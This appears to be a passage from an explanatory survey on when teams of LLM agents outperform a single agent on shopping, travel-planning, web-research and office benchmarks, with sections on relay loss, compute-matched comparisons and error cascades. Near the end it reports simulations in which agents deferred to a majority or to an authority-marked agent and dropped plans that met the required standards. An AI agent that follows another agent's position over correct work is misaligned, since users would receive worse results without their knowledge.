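To test the theory, Yu and colleagues ran the same tasks in three ways, with the same limit on total steps. A plain single agent received the request and organised its own work. A team gave each subtask to a separate worker with its own instruction and a relay. A staged single agent followed the same sequence of subtasks and roles as the team but kept the full history in one context. Because the staged agent and the team divide the task identically, a difference between their results should come from the separate contexts. The plain agent is the natural alternative to building a team.

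The researchers used five benchmarks, including one for shopping and one for travel. WebShop is a simulated shop with more than a million products. Each task specifies features, options such as a size or colour, and a maximum price, and the agent succeeds only if it buys an item that meets every requirement. The agent team had a searcher, which browsed and reported candidates with their prices and options, and a verifier, which chose one and bought it. The test covered 100 purchases.

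TravelPlanner, a benchmark that Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether agents can plan trips of several days using a fixed database of flights, accommodation, restaurants and attractions. A plan passes only if it satisfies all eight commonsense rules, such as containing no invented details, and every hard constraint. There are up to five hard constraints, covering the total budget and the traveller's wishes about rooms, house rules, food and transport. The benchmark was very difficult at first. According to *TREK* (2026), the original agent, which ran on GPT-4-Turbo and searched for its own information, passed 0.6% of the time. Yu and colleagues used the 180 requests in TravelPlanner's validation set.

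| Share of tasks | Model | Plain single agent | Staged single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, correct purchase | Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3% | 14.3% | 22.3% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 35.3% | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| | Qwen3.5-27B | 44.7% | 45.3% | 45.0% |
| TravelPlanner, all commonsense rules | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 12.8% | 4.4% | 22.8% |
| | Qwen3.5-27B | 15.0% | 16.7% | 19.4% |
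| TravelPlanner, all hard constraints | Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 5.6% | 1.1% | 17.2% |
| | Qwen3.5-27B | 43.3% | 48.9% | 25.6% |
| TravelPlanner, every rule | Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 1.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| | Qwen3.5-27B | 8.9% | 11.7% | 5.6% |

With Qwen3.5-27B, the team scored best of the three arrangements on commonsense rules and worst on hard constraints. Commonsense rules mostly concern one specialist's part of the plan, such as whether a restaurant is in the right city, and the specialists did slightly better on these than a single agent. But only 10 of the team's 180 trips passed every rule, compared with 21 for the staged agent.

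On hard constraints, the team was 16.1 percentage points ahead of the staged agent with GPT-4o-mini and 23.3 points behind it with the stronger Qwen3.5-27B. On WebShop, the team's 8.6-point lead with GPT-4o-mini became a 0.3-point deficit with Qwen3.5-27B. These results fit the idea that a weak model benefits from a short context, while a strong model can handle a long one and does worse without the information the relay left out.

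### Taking the prices out of the message

In a further WebShop experiment, Yu and colleagues changed only the searcher's report, cutting it down to product names by removing prices, features and the route to each product page. With GPT-4o-mini, correct purchases fell from 30.3% to 22.5%. This is good evidence that missing details cause failures, because the model and the division of work stayed the same.

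With Qwen3.5-27B, though, the same cut lowered the score by only one point, from 45.0% to 44.0%. This fits poorly with the theory's prediction that a stronger model suffers more from lost information. The result in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, was closer to the prediction. A relay without the objects' locations lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score by 5.2 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 1.5.

A likely explanation for the WebShop result is that the verifier could look up the missing details. It could search for a product by name and reopen its page, and a stronger model is probably better at this. The specialists on the Tucson trip could not recover the traveller's budget this way, because no search of flights or hotels returns it. When a relay omits a fact about the world, the next agent may only need a few more steps to find it, but when the fact exists only in the principal's request,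 the agent cannot recover it unless it can ask.

Agents can also fail when a relay includes the relevant item but gets it wrong. One task in WorkBench, a benchmark of office work, called for a deadline of "next Friday" when the simulated date was Thursday 30 November 2023. The correct answer was 8 December. The team's reader, running on Qwen3.5-27B, passed on 1 December, and the writer, which had instructions to trust the relay, entered that date. The staged agent, running on the same model, entered the correct date.

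Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, see such misunderstandings as a general risk when agents communicate in ordinary language. They imagine someone who wants to avoid a visitor and has a personal agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The host's agent should answer only if it already has the arrival time, but it might treat the question as a request to find out and ask the visitor, explaining who wants to know. Older multi-agent systems used message languages in which each type of message, such as a request or a promise, had a fixed meaning. The paper offers an argument but no measurements, so it doesn't show how often trip-planning teams fail this way.

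### How well the theory explains the results

Yu and colleagues did not measure either of the theory's main quantities. They treat β as a rough label for a model's capability, and they judged from the structure of each task how long a relay would have to be to include everything the next agent needs. They classed the commonsense rules as needing only short relays, and WebShop and the hard constraints as needing longer ones. For the tasks that need longer relays, the theory is compatible with a gain, a loss or no difference, depending on the unknown β.

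It predicts more firmly that a team's advantage should shrink as models improve. The advantage shrank in five of six comparisons between GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-27B. The exception was WorkBench, where the team was behind with both models but its deficit narrowed from 8.6 points to 1.4. Between Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest model, and GPT-4o-mini, the advantage shrank in only three of the six. Two of the three exceptions were the TravelPlanner measures, on which Qwen2.5-7B did so badly under every arrangement that there was little room for an advantage. The three models also differ in many ways besides capability.

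How useful the team looks depends on which single agent it is compared with. On WebShop with GPT-4o-mini, the team scored 30.3%, above the staged agent's 21.7% but below the plain agent's 35.3%. Forcing one agent through the team's stages lowered its score by 13.6 points, and separate contexts recovered only 8.6 of those points. When Yu and colleagues gave a single agent all the team's instructions at once, its score also fell, to 27.0%. The team's gain over the staged agent therefore partly made up for harm done by the stages, and one ordinary agent would have been the better choice for this shopping task with GPT-4o-mini.

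On TravelPlanner, GPT-4o-mini's team beat both single agents, so the benefit there is more than a recovery. But some of the team's 16.1-point lead on hard constraints may come from finishing plans rather than from handling money better. A plan with a missing hotel fails before the benchmark checks its cost, as happened to the staged agent on the Tucson trip. The team delivered a plan for every request, while the staged agent delivered one for 87.2% of them.

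The most serious difficulty is that much of the 23.3-point deficit with Qwen3.5-27B probably comes from one line missing from the briefs. The theory defines relay loss as useful information that was in one worker's context but is missing from its message to the next. The program left the budget out of the transport agent's brief, so it was never in that agent's context. The other hard constraints, such as cuisine and room type, did go to the relevant specialists. The part of the deficit caused by the missing budget would be weak evidence of how much a short relay can carry.

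One could test this by adding the budget to every brief and running the 180 trips again, but Yu and colleagues report no such run. The overspend is still a structural failure, since the same model avoided it under another arrangement, though a developer may be able to mostly fix it by adding one sentence to each brief that states the budget.

### Planners that track the whole trip

*HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) offers some evidence that a team can share a budget with little overhead. In this system, a coordinator divides the trip into days and suggests a budget for each, and separate agents then plan the days in parallel. A shared ledger, which is ordinary software and not a language model, records the money committed, the restaurants and attractions in the plan, and the mode of transport. If an agent picks a dinner that would push the trip over its total budget, the ledger rejects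 the choice and the agent has to try again.

An agent can also report that its day is impossible, using a short message with fixed fields for the type of problem and the estimated shortfall. The coordinator then revises the plan, for up to three rounds. On the Lisbon trip, the hotel agent could report that it was $120 short, and the coordinator could then ask for a cheaper flight. Dignum and Dignum recommend this kind of structured communication, which leaves less room for misreading than free text does.

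The full system passed every rule on 52.8% of the validation trips, compared with 43.2% without the ledger and 39.8% without the coordinator. Removing the ledger also raised the share of plans that broke the rule against repeated venues from 8% to 34%. These comparisons are persuasive because every version used the same language model. They also cast doubt on the idea that agents must relay long messages to satisfy hard constraints, since a running total is short. A total is enough to prevent overspending, but the hotel agent can't learn from it that a Sunday flight would make a more expensive room affordable.

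Bui and colleagues also found that a single agent can lose track of the budget even when it is in the agent's context. On five-day trips, a single agent that planned the days in order stayed within the budget 98% of the time on the first day, 76% on the third and 42% on the fifth. The team with the ledger still did so 91% of the time on the fifth day. The researchers attribute the single agent's decline to search results piling up and drawing the model's attention away from the original request. Part of the decline may occur because spending usually passes a total limit only towards the end of a trip, but that applies to the team as well.

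This seems to conflict with the Tucson result, in which the single context protected the budget. Two differences between the studies could explain the conflict. The agents in Bui and colleagues' comparison ran on Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than Qwen3.5-27B, so a crowded context should hurt their performance more. Their team also had a reliable way to share the budget, while the Tucson specialists had none. In the theory's terms, the ledger allowed short contexts without the loss that usually comes with them.

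Other recent planners share the budget in a similar way. In *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026), several sub-planners work in parallel on different parts of the trip. The system adds up their changes in cost and feeds the total back so that each sub-planner adjusts its choices.

A different approach is to have one agent check the plan that the others produce. In *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), one agent searches for options and another, the constraint manager, lists every rule the trip must satisfy, including unstated ones such as returning to the starting city. A planner writes an itinerary, and a checker compares it with the list. If the checker finds a mistake, the planner revises the itinerary. If no combination of the available options could work, for instance because no private room in the chosen city accepts children, another agent suggests searching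 a different city.

The researchers tested each part separately with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each one helped. A simple pipeline that searched once and then planned passed 20.6% of the validation trips. One round of checking raised this to 29.4%, but further rounds soon stopped helping, and the rate was 31.1% after three. The checker could spot a broken rule, but the planner could not repair the plan with options that no agent had searched for. Allowing new searches raised the pass rate to 44.4%.

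Choi and colleagues also tried the system with live web searches in August 2025. After each attempt they told it which constraints it had broken, and over three turns its pass rate rose from 26.1% to 83.9%. The simple pipeline reached 58.9%, and one agent doing everything reached 27.2%. The system's large advantage depends on accurate feedback about every violation. A traveller can probably notice that a plan is over budget, but may not notice that a restaurant is in the wrong city.

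### The highest scores on TravelPlanner

The table shows some of the highest scores from 2025 and 2026. Two come from teams and two from systems with a single agent.

| System | Arrangement | Model | Validation, 180 trips | Test, 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Team with a constraint manager and a checker | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.4% | 35.0% |
| Bui and colleagues | Day planners with a coordinator and a shared ledger | Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 52.8% | 52.7% |
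| Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* | One agent | Qwen2.5-7B, trained for the task | – | 62.8% |
| Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026), in *State-Centric Decision Process* | One model in a fixed loop, with software that filters the options | GPT-4o | 65.6% | – |

Wu and colleagues trained a single agent to plan better instead of adding more agents. They first trained a small model on 1,198 successful planning runs by a stronger model. Then they had it practise on about 1,000 invented requests and rewarded it according to how many rules its plans met. The model passed 0.1% of the test trips before any of this training and 19.7% after the first stage. They report that leading models without such training, such as Kimi-K2.5, pass less than 15%. So even a small model can learn to complete some long planning tasks on its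 own.

The ten-point difference doesn't prove that a single agent is better, because it could be explained by how little training Bui and colleagues' system had, at only 45 requests. Their comparison with a single sequential agent is fairer, because they trained that agent with the same model, data and tools. The single agent passed 44.0% of the test trips and the team passed 52.7%. But the single agent's results ranged from 32.5% to 50.4% across four training runs, so the size of the team's lead is uncertain.

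In Jeong and colleagues' method, the model states what should be true after its next step, takes the step and checks the result. On TravelPlanner, software also removes the options that would break the budget or another constraint before the model chooses, which probably helps explain why 93.9% of the plans met all the hard constraints. This filter replaces much of what a budget agent would do, but it needs the constraints in a form that a program can apply. The overall pass rate was the same as the pass rate on commonsense rules, so every plan that failed had broken at least one commonsense rule.

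The same researchers ran several older single-agent methods, which went over budget on 20% to 30% of the trips where meeting the budget was possible. All of these methods gave the model the budget and relied on the model to do the arithmetic.

Scores like these are hard to compare because the systems differ in model, training and the help they get from software. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) says it would be inappropriate to compare its hierarchical team directly with TravelPlanner's single-agent results, so it reports scores for its method running as a single agent.

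Newer models do better on hard constraints, at least on other tests. In *Trip+* (2026), a benchmark in which travellers change their requests during a conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.90 out of 1 for hard constraints in its valid plans, but 0.77 for preserving the traveller's earlier requests. A single agent has the whole conversation in its context and doesn't depend on other agents to pass details along, but it can still ignore the wedding the traveller mentioned when it plans the return flight.

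## When do several agents do better than one?

Several agents can search more of the web in an hour than one can, and one may notice a mistake in another's plan. A single agent keeps every fare and instruction in one context and doesn't need to exchange messages. Which works better depends on the task, the model and the budget.

### The case for a team

Suppose the Lisbon traveller needs a flight, a hotel and an airport transfer, and the three searches take 12, 30 and 10 steps. One agent working in order needs 52 steps. Three agents that start together finish after 30, when the hotel search ends. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), which deals with web research by a main agent and its helpers, also measures delay by the longest branch. It warns that redundant helpers can make a team look faster than it is. A second flight agent that repeated the same 12 steps would raise total work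 to 64 steps and the ratio of total work to delay from 1.7 to 2.1, but the traveller would still wait 30 steps.

Several agents can also work in separate contexts. In the programming tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, a main agent can hand subtasks to subagents, each with its own context and a short list of permitted tools. According to *MS-Eval* (2026), this keeps raw findings away from the main agent, whose decisions get worse as its context fills up. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) also favours teams for material that is too long for one agent to read.

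*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds two more reasons to use several agents, specialisation and checking. Each specialist can run on the model that suits its job, and a second agent can criticise a result or work it out again from the start.

### The case for one agent

Tran and Kiela (2026) argue for a single agent in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They rely on the principle behind relay information loss, that a message cannot contain more information about the answer than the context it came from. An ideal reader of the full context would therefore make no more mistakes than an ideal reader of the message.

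Unlike an ideal reader, a real model can miss a relevant line in a long context. The principle also applies only to a message and the context of the agent that wrote it. If three agents read three times as many pages as one agent could, their messages may include facts that the single agent never saw.

One agent can also have some of a team's advantages. *W&D* (2026) describes an agent that searches in parallel without helpers by making many tool calls in the same step and reading all the results itself. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes replacing teams with one agent that has a library of skills, each covering what a specialist used to do. Accuracy on mathematics, programming and multi-document questions stayed about the same, while token use fell by 54% and waiting time by half.

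### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with the four kinds of team described for the Lisbon trip: independent workers, a centralized team under an orchestrator, a decentralized team of peers, and a hybrid. The latest version covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5. Every arrangement had the same tools and task prompts, and the teams typically had three working agents.

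The table gives one agent's average success rate and each team's percentage change relative to it. If the single agent succeeds 30% of the time, a team listed at +10% succeeds 33% of the time, not 40%.

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% | – |
| Finance-Agent (analysts' questions) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +73.1% |
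| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −39.1% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −2.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | −6.5% | −14.5% |

Averaged over all the benchmarks and team designs, the change was −0.3%, but it varied greatly between tasks. BrowseComp-Plus is the closest of the six to shopping and travel, because an agent has to find and combine facts from several websites. The best team design raised the success rate on that benchmark only from 31.8% to 34.7%. The last two benchmarks used 20 tasks each, so their small differences mean little.

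### Why finance gained and planning lost

The execution traces suggest why the results differ so much. A single agent working on a finance question searched for news of a merger, then looked at company filings, and used up its remaining turns without researching the question broadly enough. In a centralized team, one agent researched the news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the effect on operations. None of them needed another's answer before starting, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

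In PlanCraft, each step changes which steps are possible next. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into place and crafted the wall. The centralized team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. But the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third job was necessary, and the team spent the rest of its effort on coordination.

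Planning a trip involves some tasks that agents can do at the same time and others that they must do in order. Several agents can collect Lisbon hotel prices at once, much as the finance team collected its facts, but they can't choose which nights to book until the flight is settled.

The independent team's design also matters, because its final step joined the agents' outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote. In finance, where the agents' findings can complement one another, that still raised the success rate by 57%. But a BrowseComp-Plus question has one right answer, and joining three different answers together doesn't settle which is right. This probably accounts for much of the 35% loss, though Kim and colleagues did not test a version with voting.

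### How equal were the budgets?

Coordination took many extra turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task. Independent agents took 58% more, decentralized teams 263% more, centralized teams 285% more and hybrid teams 515% more. The study also calls these percentages message overhead, which can't be quite right because the independent agents sent each other no messages.

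Kim and colleagues report that they matched total reasoning tokens across all arrangements, at an average of 4,800 per trial. Other numbers in the study are hard to reconcile with this. The centralized team and the single agent succeeded about equally often (46.3% and 46.6%), but the team had 3.1 times fewer successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that it used about three times as many tokens. Also, a single agent could take at most ten steps, while three debating agents could take up to 27 in total.

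If the teams did have more compute, their losses on PlanCraft are stronger evidence than their gains in finance, because the extra compute may explain part of the gains, while a lack of compute can't explain the losses.

### The threshold of about 45%

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts how often a configuration succeeds. It implies that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This is plausible because an agent that is usually right leaves a team little to improve, while the overhead of coordination stays the same.

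In the formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × *p*

where *p* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero at *p* ≈ 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. The trouble is that the first coefficient is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which by itself would allow a threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

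The second coefficient, which combines single-agent success with the number of agents and underlies the threshold, is also weaker than it first appears. Kim and colleagues applied two stricter checks, one that allows for having only six benchmarks and another that corrects for testing 19 coefficients at once. The coefficient missed the usual 5% standard on both (*p*-values of 0.105 and 0.084). Kim and colleagues call the falling return from extra agents their most robust finding because a different coefficient, for single-agent success alone, passed both checks. That coefficient shows only that systems do better on tasks where a single agent also does well.

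More direct evidence comes from the two newest benchmarks, where the threshold correctly predicted whether teams would beat a single agent for 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The published scores reproduce that figure if the single agent is compared with the best of the four teams. In 15 of the 16 cases, that team beat the single agent when the agent scored below 45% and failed to beat it otherwise. However, each score is based on only 20 tasks, so luck would produce some of this pattern. A lucky run can lift a single agent's score above 45% and also make it harder for the teams to beat.

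The averages in the table fit the 45% figure less well. The decentralized team did better than a single agent on WorkBench, even though the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time. Three of the four teams did worse than a single agent on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time. The 45% figure is best treated as a rough warning that teams help less on tasks one agent handles well.

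### What the 17.2-fold figure measures

In the study, independent agents "amplify" errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for decentralized teams, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for centralized ones. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Google's own summary (Kim and Liu, 2026), describes error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. A reader could easily conclude that a team without an orchestrator makes 17 times as many mistakes.

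In the study's summary figures, one agent failed 53% of its tasks and the independent agents failed 63%, or about 1.2 times as many. Even a team that failed every task would have less than twice as many failures as the single agent. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of task error rates between about 1.1 and 1.3.

The 17.2 is a different quantity, an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the execution traces. The figure is puzzling for independent agents, because the same study records no coordination failures for them. The measure also didn't predict success well. Neither it nor its combination with the number of tools had a significant effect (*p* = 0.658 and 0.332). Its combination with single-agent success passed one of the two stricter checks, so the measure may still carry some information.

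The comparison still suggests that some step should check the agents' answers against each other before they reach the user. The independent design can't show how a mistake passes from one agent to the next, because its agents never read each other's work.

### How far the formula reaches

R-squared measures how much of the variation in success a formula accounts for, from 0 for none to 1 for all. When Kim and colleagues tested the full formula on configurations they had left out of the fitting, its R-squared was 0.373. A much simpler formula that used only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the measurements of overhead, redundancy, messages and error amplification added very little. The earlier version that Kim and Liu describe had a higher R-squared, 0.513, but it covered only 180 configurations and four benchmarks.

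The formula still picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations left out, compared with 54% for a formula based on capability alone and 20% for random choice. It can pick correctly even when its predictions are inaccurate, because it only needs to identify which arrangement does best. If it predicts 50% for one agent and 55% for a team when the real figures are 20% and 25%, both predictions are far too high, but it still correctly picks the team.

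The 87% applies to new configurations on the same six benchmarks. Shopping or trip planning would be a new kind of task, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't predict success rates well on a benchmark that wasn't used to fit it. Even on BrowseComp-Plus, it wrongly predicted that a hybrid team would be best for three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. A centralized or decentralized team was best for each. A developer could use the study to decide which arrangements to test first, but shouldn't rely on the formula alone to pick one.

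### Comparisons with equal budgets

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) accounts for compute more carefully. It proposes that testers credit communication with a gain only if the team beats a single model that had at least as many resources. They can rule out a gain if a single model with no more resources did as well as the team.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then re-examined nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten one attempt by a single model, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the single model could make several attempts and combine them. In 474 comparisons where the single model had several attempts or a matched budget, the team did no better 74% of the time and trailed by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The gap was only 1.2 points in the 114 comparisons that matched a specific resource. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the 74% is not an estimate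 of how often teams in general fail to beat a single model.

In one of those studies, Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the text that a model writes while reasoning before its answer. The questions required several facts in a row, such as who directed a film and then where that director was born. The table averages results across four models and two sets of questions.

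| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Best team design |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

A single agent did better at every limit except the smallest, which left too little room for useful reasoning with one agent or several. Its lead nearly disappeared at the largest limits, so these results favour one agent mainly because it is simpler and used fewer tokens.

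The two arrangements often got different questions right. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a team working in sequence answered 72 questions that the single agent missed, and the single agent answered 124 that the team missed. The team considered about twice as many people, places and things per question. That helped when the single agent had searched too narrowly, but at other times the team strayed from the question.

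Tran and Kiela also deliberately damaged the context. The team did better than the single agent when they replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, but the single agent still did better when they only added irrelevant sentences on the same topic. A cluttered shopping page is probably more like the second case. But the agents had no tools in this experiment, so it cannot show whether a team finds better pages.

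An experiment in *PACE* shows how badly a team can do when evidence that one agent could easily read is split among its members. Five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw four clues that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also had two private clues from the six that favoured the right one. After debating, they chose correctly 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. One copy that saw all the clues was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth as many tokens. The agents all mentioned all of their private clues on only 6% of the problems. Stronger models may share evidence more reliably, but this result is a reason not to split up a short brief.

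The evidence for teams is better when agents have to search. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang et al., 2026) compared six team designs with a single agent, all using GPT-4.1. On ten benchmarks of mostly reasoning and programming, one design scored 3.1 points higher than the single agent while using 27% more tokens, and the other five scored lower. But one of those five, Jarvis, did best on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. It solved 46.7% of them, compared with 37.6% for the single agent, and used 28% fewer tokens. Under the rule in *PACE*, this counts as a real gain with respect to tokens, because the single agent used more of them.

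Two details weaken the result. Fu and colleagues ran GAIA only once. Their "single agent" could also delegate web research to a search helper with its own ten-step limit, so it was arguably already a small multi-agent system by the definition used for the Lisbon team. The comparison may therefore show that one way of dividing the work was better than another.

### Do better models need teams less?

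Gao, Li and colleagues found in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) that the benefit of using a team shrinks as models improve. They attribute this to better memory, tool use and reasoning over long contexts, which remove many of the reasons for dividing the work. The trip-planning and shopping results of Yu and colleagues were mostly consistent with this finding.

Results from 2026 are more mixed. *WybeCoder* (2026) tested agents on writing programs and proving them correct. Splitting the work into subgoals clearly helped Gemini 3, but Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 did better with agents that worked straight through. Kim and colleagues found a similar divide on BrowseComp-Plus. The best team raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34% to 48%. All three models scored the same on the study's index of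 general intelligence, so a team may make up for a particular weakness in how a model searches that a general score doesn't show.

Stronger models still gain from teams on BrowseComp, the web-research benchmark from which BrowseComp-Plus derives. R&D World (2026) lists scores from Anthropic's own reports, in which Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 84.3% alone to 88.5% in a team, and the stronger Claude Mythos 5 rose from 88.0% to 93.3%. Both models scored far above the supposed 45% threshold even alone, and the stronger one gained more. The published comparison doesn't give the budgets, so extra searching could explain some or all of the gains.

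Upgrading the model can help as much as adding agents. The leaderboard site Steel.dev lists Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, at 90.8% on BrowseComp as a single agent with a budget of ten million tokens, higher than the Opus 4.8 team. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 still includes separate multi-agent tests, including one on BrowseComp, so the company evidently hasn't concluded that better models make teams pointless. Kim and Liu argue that better models will increase the demand for teams, provided the team's arrangement suits the task.

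More agents can also improve a search without improving the final choice. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), three agents worked in parallel on machine-learning problems. Their best attempt was better than a lone agent's best, but they were worse at recognising which of their attempts was best, and their final submissions were similar in quality to the lone agent's. A shopping team could likewise find a cheaper pair of headphones and then buy a more expensive pair.

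The claim that teams matter less as models improve seems too general. It fits many reasoning and programming tasks, but evidence from the strongest models suggests that teams still help with wide web searches. Nobody has yet shown how much they help at equal cost.

### What developers choose

In 2025, Anthropic's engineers published an account of a multi-agent system they had built for research. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding systems, quotes their warning that such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. That figure doesn't show how many more tokens a team of agents uses than one agent with tools. The engineers also wrote that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can truly run in parallel than research does. According to Tran and Kiela, Anthropic itself attributes much of the team's advantage to the additional compute.

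Other developers have argued for using one agent, including Graham Neubig of OpenHands, which makes an open-source coding agent, in *Don't sleep on single-agent systems* (2024) and the company Cognition in *Don't build multi-agents* (2025). *Harness Engineering* recommends staying with one agent until a developer can point to a broad search phase in which parallel agents would clearly do better. Many coding products now compromise by using one main agent that calls on helpers when it needs them.

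An orchestrator can also learn when to divide the work. *MAS-Orchestra* (2026) trained one to design a team for each task. On BrowseComp-Plus questions, it learned to start three or four searches in parallel and have another agent combine the results. On tasks with little to divide, it learned within 20 training steps to give the whole job to a single agent.

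## How does one agent's mistake spread to the others?

When several agents divide up the work of planning a trip, one agent's mistake can reach the others. Suppose the Lisbon traveller's flight leaves Boston on Wednesday evening and lands on Thursday morning. The hotel agent mistakes the departure date for the arrival date and books four nights from Wednesday. It then passes on the message "Hotel confirmed, check-in Wednesday" without mentioning that it worked out the date from the flight's departure time, so the next agent can't tell where the date came from.

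The transfer agent reads the relayed message, orders an airport car for Wednesday and reports that the pickup matches the hotel booking. The orchestrator now has two messages with the same date, and a checker that compares them finds no conflict. But the transfer agent copied its date from the hotel agent, so the second message adds no evidence that the date is right. The traveller pays for a night she spends on the plane, finds no car waiting on Thursday, and loses her room a day early.

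This is an error cascade, in which one agent's mistake spreads to others that build on it. The hotel agent made the mistake, but it spread because of the interaction structure, in which no later agent compared the date with the ticket.

Agents can also defer to a majority or to another agent's rank. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations that changed only how the agents interacted and kept their roles, prompts and objectives fixed. When agents discussed a question over several rounds, the majority view tended to prevail even if the moderator initially opposed it. When one agent had a mark of authority, later agents followed its position and dropped plans that met the required standards.

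### What the arithmetic shows

As in the five-agent chain described earlier, independent errors add up whether one agent or several take the steps. Ten steps that are each right 95% of the time give a correct trip about 60% of the time. If a checking step catches and repairs 80% of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the whole trip is right about 90% of the time. This assumes that the check never spoils a correct step. If it spoils 1% of them, the figure drops to about 82%.

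Voting helps only if the agents reach their answers separately. Suppose three agents are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

If the second and third agents copy the first, the majority is right only 90% of the time. Even one copier removes the benefit of voting, because the first agent and its copier always outvote the third. The team then costs three times as much as one agent and is no more accurate, though the agents' agreement makes the answer look safer.

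### Why copying can be sensible for each agent and bad for the group

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) shows that people can copy a mistake even when each of them reasons correctly. In its example, 100 people choose in turn between two restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private hint, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the one person whose hint favours A chooses first.

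The first person goes to A. The second person can tell that her hint favoured A, which cancels out his own hint for B. That leaves only the 51% chance that A is better, so he goes to A too. He would have done so whatever his hint was, so his choice gives the third person no new information. She is in the same position as he was and also chooses A, as does everyone after her, so all 100 people eat at A. If the second person had followed his own hint, the third would have learned of it and chosen B, and so would everyone after her.

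*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calculates how often this goes wrong. It defines an informational cascade as a situation in which a person's action no longer depends on their private information. In its basic model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability *p* and sees the earlier choices but not the earlier signals. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

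Suppose the thing is good. The first person adopts it if her signal is right. The second then adopts it if his signal is also right, or if his signal is wrong and the coin favours adopting. Both therefore adopt with probability

*p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/2 = *p*(1 + *p*)/2

After two adoptions, the third person adopts whatever her signal says, and so does everyone after her. By the same reasoning, the first two both reject with probability (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2, which starts a wrong cascade. Otherwise their choices cancel out and the third person starts afresh. The probability that the group ends up in the correct cascade is therefore

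*p*(1 + *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]

If each signal is right 75% of the time, the group settles on the wrong choice 19% of the time, no matter how many people join later. If 100 people each voted based only on their own signal, the majority would almost never be wrong.

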